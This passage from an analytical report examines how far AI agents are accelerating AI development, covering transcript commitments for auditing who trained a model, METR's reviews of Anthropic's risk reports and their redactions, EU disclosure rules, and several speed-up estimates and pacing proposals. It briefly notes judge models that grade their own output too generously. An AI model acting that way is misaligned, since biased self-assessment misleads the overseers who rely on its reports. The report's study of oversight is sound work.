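Commitments are more useful for establishing when something happened. If the company hashes the agent's transcript as the agent works and gives the hashes to an outsider before the training run starts, it cannot later write a transcript to fit the result. An auditor could then check that the transcript contains the settings used in the run, and use a proof of training to check that those settings produced the released model. These checks would not detect human help outside the transcript, so the auditor has to look for that through access records and interviews.

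### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No company has published an audit of this kind for a single training run. The closest public examples are METR's two reviews of what Anthropic said about automated research in its risk reports. They concern whether Anthropic's models could automate research or had sped it up, rather than who trained a particular model. They still show how much an outside reviewer can learn from internal evidence and how much of that evidence the reviewer can share.

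In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model did too well on most of the tests for them to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, drew on the survey questions, some results from internal monitoring, an internal review of the report and written answers to METR's questions.

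The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

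The wording also pointed towards a low answer. Staff read in the survey's opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR doubted that people can judge such things well, whatever the wording, because it had found in its own experiments that developers often misjudge how much AI affects their work.

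Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

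A deeper objection was that ruling out full automation does not rule out a large speed-up. Progress could become much faster if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

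Anthropic gave METR far more information for the second review. From 12 August to 29 October, METR received figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

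METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic and METR disagreed less about the numbers than about how to describe them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading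 indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's argument is stronger, because nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version could have assumed a comfortable margin that Anthropic's own analysis did not support. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among the changes since the previous report.

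### The right to redact

The terms of METR's work changed during the year. Between the two reviews, METR published a shorter review of a different section of the August report, which covered misaligned behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to do this review before Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators.

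| Review | Evidence METR used | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | Survey questions, some monitoring results, written answers | Could veto the review or redact it | Nothing |
| October, misaligned behaviour | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto the review or redact it | Nothing |
| November, automated research | 11 weeks of internal figures and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

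The last entry comes from the companion report to the November review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose estimate of the speed-up is discussed in the next section. Greater access therefore came with heavier redaction, which makes sense because METR had previously seen little that was worth redacting. METR reports that Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This is believable, since figures on what makes training work would be valuable to a competitor. It also means that Anthropic has the strongest commercial reason to withhold the evidence most useful for judging its claims.

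METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might interpret it differently. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

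### Disclosure rules

METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

The form has a separate section for synthetic data. A company must state whether it used AI-generated data that it had created for training, including through distillation, and give the type of data, such as text or images. It must also name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and describe any others it used, including its own unreleased models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the level of detail varies by data source to protect trade secrets.

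This could help with the disputes over distillation. A company that trained on a competitor's answers would be breaking a legal duty if it left that model out of its summary, but not if it left it out of a blog post. The form is much less useful for checking who did the training. It covers models that wrote data, but not who selected the data, started the runs or chose the method. A judge model that only returned scores might not count as having generated data. In the invented case, the summary would be the same whether the agent had made 10 decisions or none.

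The United States has no equivalent law, but six companies have made voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

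- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The listed commitments don't specify when the auditors must finish, what they may see or what they may publish. An auditor with access to transcripts, scheduler logs and comparison runs could settle most claims about who trained a model, but a company could meet the December deadline by hiring one who sees only its written policies.

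## What AI-run training does to the pace of development

People use three kinds of figures to describe how much AI is speeding up its own development, and often treat them as interchangeable. Usage figures count things such as lines of code or agent actions. Automation figures estimate how much of the work AI does, and speed figures estimate how much faster the models are improving. Usage can double with no effect on speed, for example if the extra code goes into tools that nobody needed. AI can also take over half of a company's tasks while a person still has to do the task that determines the next release date.

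### How much AI the staff use

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times as much in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that eightfold "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

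Counts of agent activity have the same weakness. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development work", IT之家, 2026). An agent that tries a failing command a hundred times adds a hundred decisions to such a total without completing any work.

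### Anthropic's automation index

The 26% in that title comes from an index that Anthropic published in September to measure how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. In between, AI assists at AL1, collaborates at AL2 and leads at AL3, and at AL4 it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. For example, if an engineer choosing a learning rate asks Claude to explain the options, Claude is assisting. If Claude plans the tests, runs them and recommends a value for the engineer to approve, it is probably leading.

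By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% and did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, some more detailed than others. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the work, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels.

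A Claude judge may be too generous to Claude, like the judge models described earlier that favoured their own output. The written record may also make Claude look more independent than it was, for example if a researcher rules out two approaches in conversation and then asks Claude to plan the third. Anthropic could test for both problems by asking the people who did the work to grade a random sample of it.

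Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the rise, though. A judge that wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of tasks would have reported about 10% in February as well, if Anthropic graded both months the same way. The index's threshold is a more serious concern. Many tasks could have been just below "leads" in February and just above it in August, so a modest improvement in Claude could have produced a large jump in the index.

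### Why the share of work is not the speed

Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does it k times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed-up would be only 2, because the other half would still take as long as before.

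If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and nothing else had changed, Anthropic would be working 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the work has probably become faster too, since Claude collaborates on most of it. If Claude does its 26% ten times as fast, doubles people's speed on another 64%, and makes no difference to the last 10%, the overall speed-up is 2.2. If it raises people's speed on the 64% by only 20%, the overall speed-up is 1.5. The automation index would be the same in both cases. These calculations treat the 26% as a share of time. If it is a share of the number of tasks, and Claude leads mostly short ones, the effect is smaller.

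The formula assumes that tasks follow one another, but much of the work on a new model happens in parallel. For example, a company might release a model every twelve weeks, or 4.3 a year, and have an agent that saves two weeks, about what Liu estimated for Sol's work on Luna. If nothing else holds up the release, the company can release 5.2 models a year, 20% more. But if safety testing runs alongside training and takes eleven weeks, the agent brings the release forward by only one week, and the company releases 4.7 models a year. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because each model may improve less on the one before.

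### How much faster researchers work

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict definition of a speed-up for researchers. A fourfold speed-up means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its current AI tools and having no AI but every technical employee working four times as fast, including when thinking and in meetings. In March 2026, the median answer in Anthropic's staff survey was that AI had raised output fourfold. The Redwood post calls a fourfold speed-up in this strict sense very unlikely.

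Answers to such surveys depend heavily on the question. In a survey published in May (METR 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

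AI tools have improved a lot since then, but METR has had trouble repeating the measurement. In its second trial, which began in August 2025, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say this probably led the trial to underestimate the benefit of AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The researchers consider the results too unreliable to show how much AI now helps.

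Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tries to work out the speed-up from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code instead. His simplest model is

U = M^β

where U is the researchers' speed-up, M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that went into coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be about a half, so U is the square root of 8, or 2.8. He assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code.

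The earlier formula gives a lower answer because it keeps the mix of work fixed. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the speed-up would be only 1.8, and the researcher would complete 1.8 times as many projects and write 1.8 times as much code. With a fixed mix, the amount of code could never more than double, however fast coding became. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that researchers changed how they work. Kwa infers that they found worthwhile uses for the extra code, such as running analyses they would once have skipped.

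He then varies how easily code can take the place of other research work, measured by the elasticity of substitution. At a low elasticity, extra code is worth little without more thinking to go with it. At a high one, researchers can make up for less thinking with more code. The answer barely changes:

| Elasticity | Increase in coding speed needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researchers' speed-up |
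|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers write eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which also frees a lot of time for everything else. When it is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speedup is enough for the same increase. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

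The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is his rough central estimate from METR's first trial, the speed-up falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be producing code that hardly matters. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of it were useless, the eightfold rise in code would shrink to a 2.7-fold rise, and the simple model would give a speed-up of 1.6.

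Kwa estimates about 2.5 and notes that some of his colleagues disagree. His main conclusion, that the figure is probably above 2, depends on researchers spending their time where it is most useful. They may instead write more code because it has become easy and enjoyable, so 2.5 is better treated as a plausible estimate than as a measurement.

Faster researchers also don't speed up development by the same amount, because research needs computing for experiments. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

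speed-up of research and development = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, overall development is 1.7 times as fast when researchers work 2.5 times as fast, and 1.8 times as fast when they work 2.8 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace requires researchers to work 3.5 times as fast.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic instead starts with how quickly the models improved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic during the eleven weeks described earlier. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

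The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
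| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic's models made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the main method, and the second row shows that the choice of method affects the estimate about as much as that uncertainty does. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

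METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's scores a better guide to real progress. The first explanation would make the 1.9 less trustworthy and the second would make it more so, so quoting the 1.9 without the 1.4 is risky.

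Including unreleased models also changes the result. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests a compromise. It redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts. METR's chart shows the index rising by about 29 points a year, so the old rate was about 15. A one-off jump of 4 points followed by a rise of 25 points would produce the same total in the first year, but the next year's rise would be only 25 unless there was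 another jump.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025.

The 80% applies to the increase in speed. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would have been 1.18. On that reading, AI makes development about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the 1.4 estimate, the same calculation gives 1.3. Neither result supports the claim that AI alone has doubled the pace of development, though the wide margins of error don't rule it out.

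Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions also covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Bot Mutiny also describes some limits on METR's independence. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for evidence of it.

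There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but weaker evidence that the pace has doubled. The estimate of how much AI contributed to the speedup relies largely on METR's judgment. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

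### The case for a lasting speed-up

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled the pace of progress, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

She argues that progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to account for half of it. Compute is still growing at its old rate, so it still contributes 0.5 of the old pace, and algorithms must contribute 1.5 for the overall pace to double. Algorithmic progress must therefore be three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to account for two-thirds of progress, it must be 2.5 times as fast.

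Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain from faster researchers alone is the square root of their speed-up, so a threefold gain requires them to work nine times as fast. Allowing for other weightings, Cotra estimates that they would need to work four to nine times as fast.

Finally, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner when they work faster, so each later one takes more work. Cotra therefore tentatively estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She notes that informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a factor of about 12.

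Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is much lower than Cotra's, but it describes the second quarter of 2026, counts only help with coding and works forwards from the amount of code. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of progress caused by AI, so any error in that starting point grows at every step. If AI makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, and algorithms used to supply half of that progress, the same steps require algorithmic progress to be 1.6 times as fast and researchers to be about 2.6 times as fast, before the allowance for harder problems. That second figure is close to Kwa's. Cotra's higher estimate agrees with the staff reports, but this is weak support because METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their speed.

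If AI does speed up researchers this much, they could use the time saved to build better models, which would speed them up further. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year. Anthropic has redacted most of the analysis behind this finding as well.

According to Cotra, the company told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

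In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available, and outsiders have usually overestimated the compute involved. If progress depends mainly on ideas, there is another reason to expect the speed-up to last, because agents that help to find and test ideas can speed up progress without waiting for larger data centres.

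His account also slightly lowers Cotra's estimate. If algorithms supplied 80% of past progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.25 times as fast and researchers to work about 5 times as fast, before the allowance for harder problems.

### What could slow it down

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his point about algorithms, because researchers need many experiments to find out which ideas work. The need for experiments limits a speed-up less if better thinking can replace some of them. Suppose researchers' work and compute matter equally, and compute stays fixed. If careful researchers can get more from each experiment, research might speed up by a factor of the square root of k when they work k times as fast. If there is little scope for that, it might speed up by a factor of only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/k), which is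 the earlier formula with half of the work unchanged.

| Researchers' speed-up | Research speed-up if thinking can replace many experiments | Research speed-up if it can replace few |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

On the pessimistic assumption, the speed-up never exceeds 2. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's result rules out such strong bottlenecks, because the pace of progress has already roughly doubled without running into one. This is persuasive if the 1.9 estimate is right and AI caused most of the increase, because by Cotra's reasoning algorithmic progress would then need to have sped up by more than the pessimistic assumption allows. But the all-developer estimate of 1.4 requires algorithmic progress to be only 1.8 times as fast, which the pessimistic assumption permits if researchers work ten times as fast.

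Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could matter later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, so researchers could not find them by running more small experiments. He therefore takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Kwa points out that compute isn't fixed. By his figures it triples every year, and using a formula from Greenblatt, he calculates that this increases research input 1.6-fold even if researchers don't speed up.

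Judgment about what to work on may also limit the pace. In April Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AI's benefit was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The agents in the experiments described earlier tended to settle on similar ideas, which is consistent with this. An agent that runs ten times as many experiments on the wrong idea uses more compute but makes little progress. If people still choose the direction, their decisions take up a growing share of the total time as everything else gets faster.

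This limit may also be moving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. That time has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. They also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

The largest gap in the evidence is still work without a clear score. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covers well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that models are reaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks behind that estimate. Agents can improve a small model's arithmetic by trying 150 methods and keeping the best, but they cannot do this for a quality that nobody knows how to measure, such as whether a research plan is worth a year's effort. Models can also score fairly well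 without producing usable work, as in Epoch AI's test described earlier. Progress could therefore accelerate on tasks with clear scores while being much slower elsewhere.

Forecasters who know this evidence still disagree. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the automation index, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the tasks Claude already leads are probably easier to automate than the others, and the speed formula shows that a few slow tasks can hold back the rest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

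### Proposals that depend on these measures

Several proposals to slow AI development would set limits based on such measurements. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. Companies would pass each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for tracking progress. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pre-training loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. If agents made post-training much more effective, models could become far more capable while their pre-training loss stayed the same.

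In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to improve capabilities, with independent auditors verifying how companies use their compute. They estimate that this could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The limit needs a definition of capabilities work that companies cannot evade by relabelling projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which deliberately counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. A ban on recursive self-improvement would need a measurable line between AI that helps researchers and AI that improves its successors. Without one, the ban could outlaw routine uses such as synthetic data, or miss an agent that makes most of the decisions while a person signs them off.
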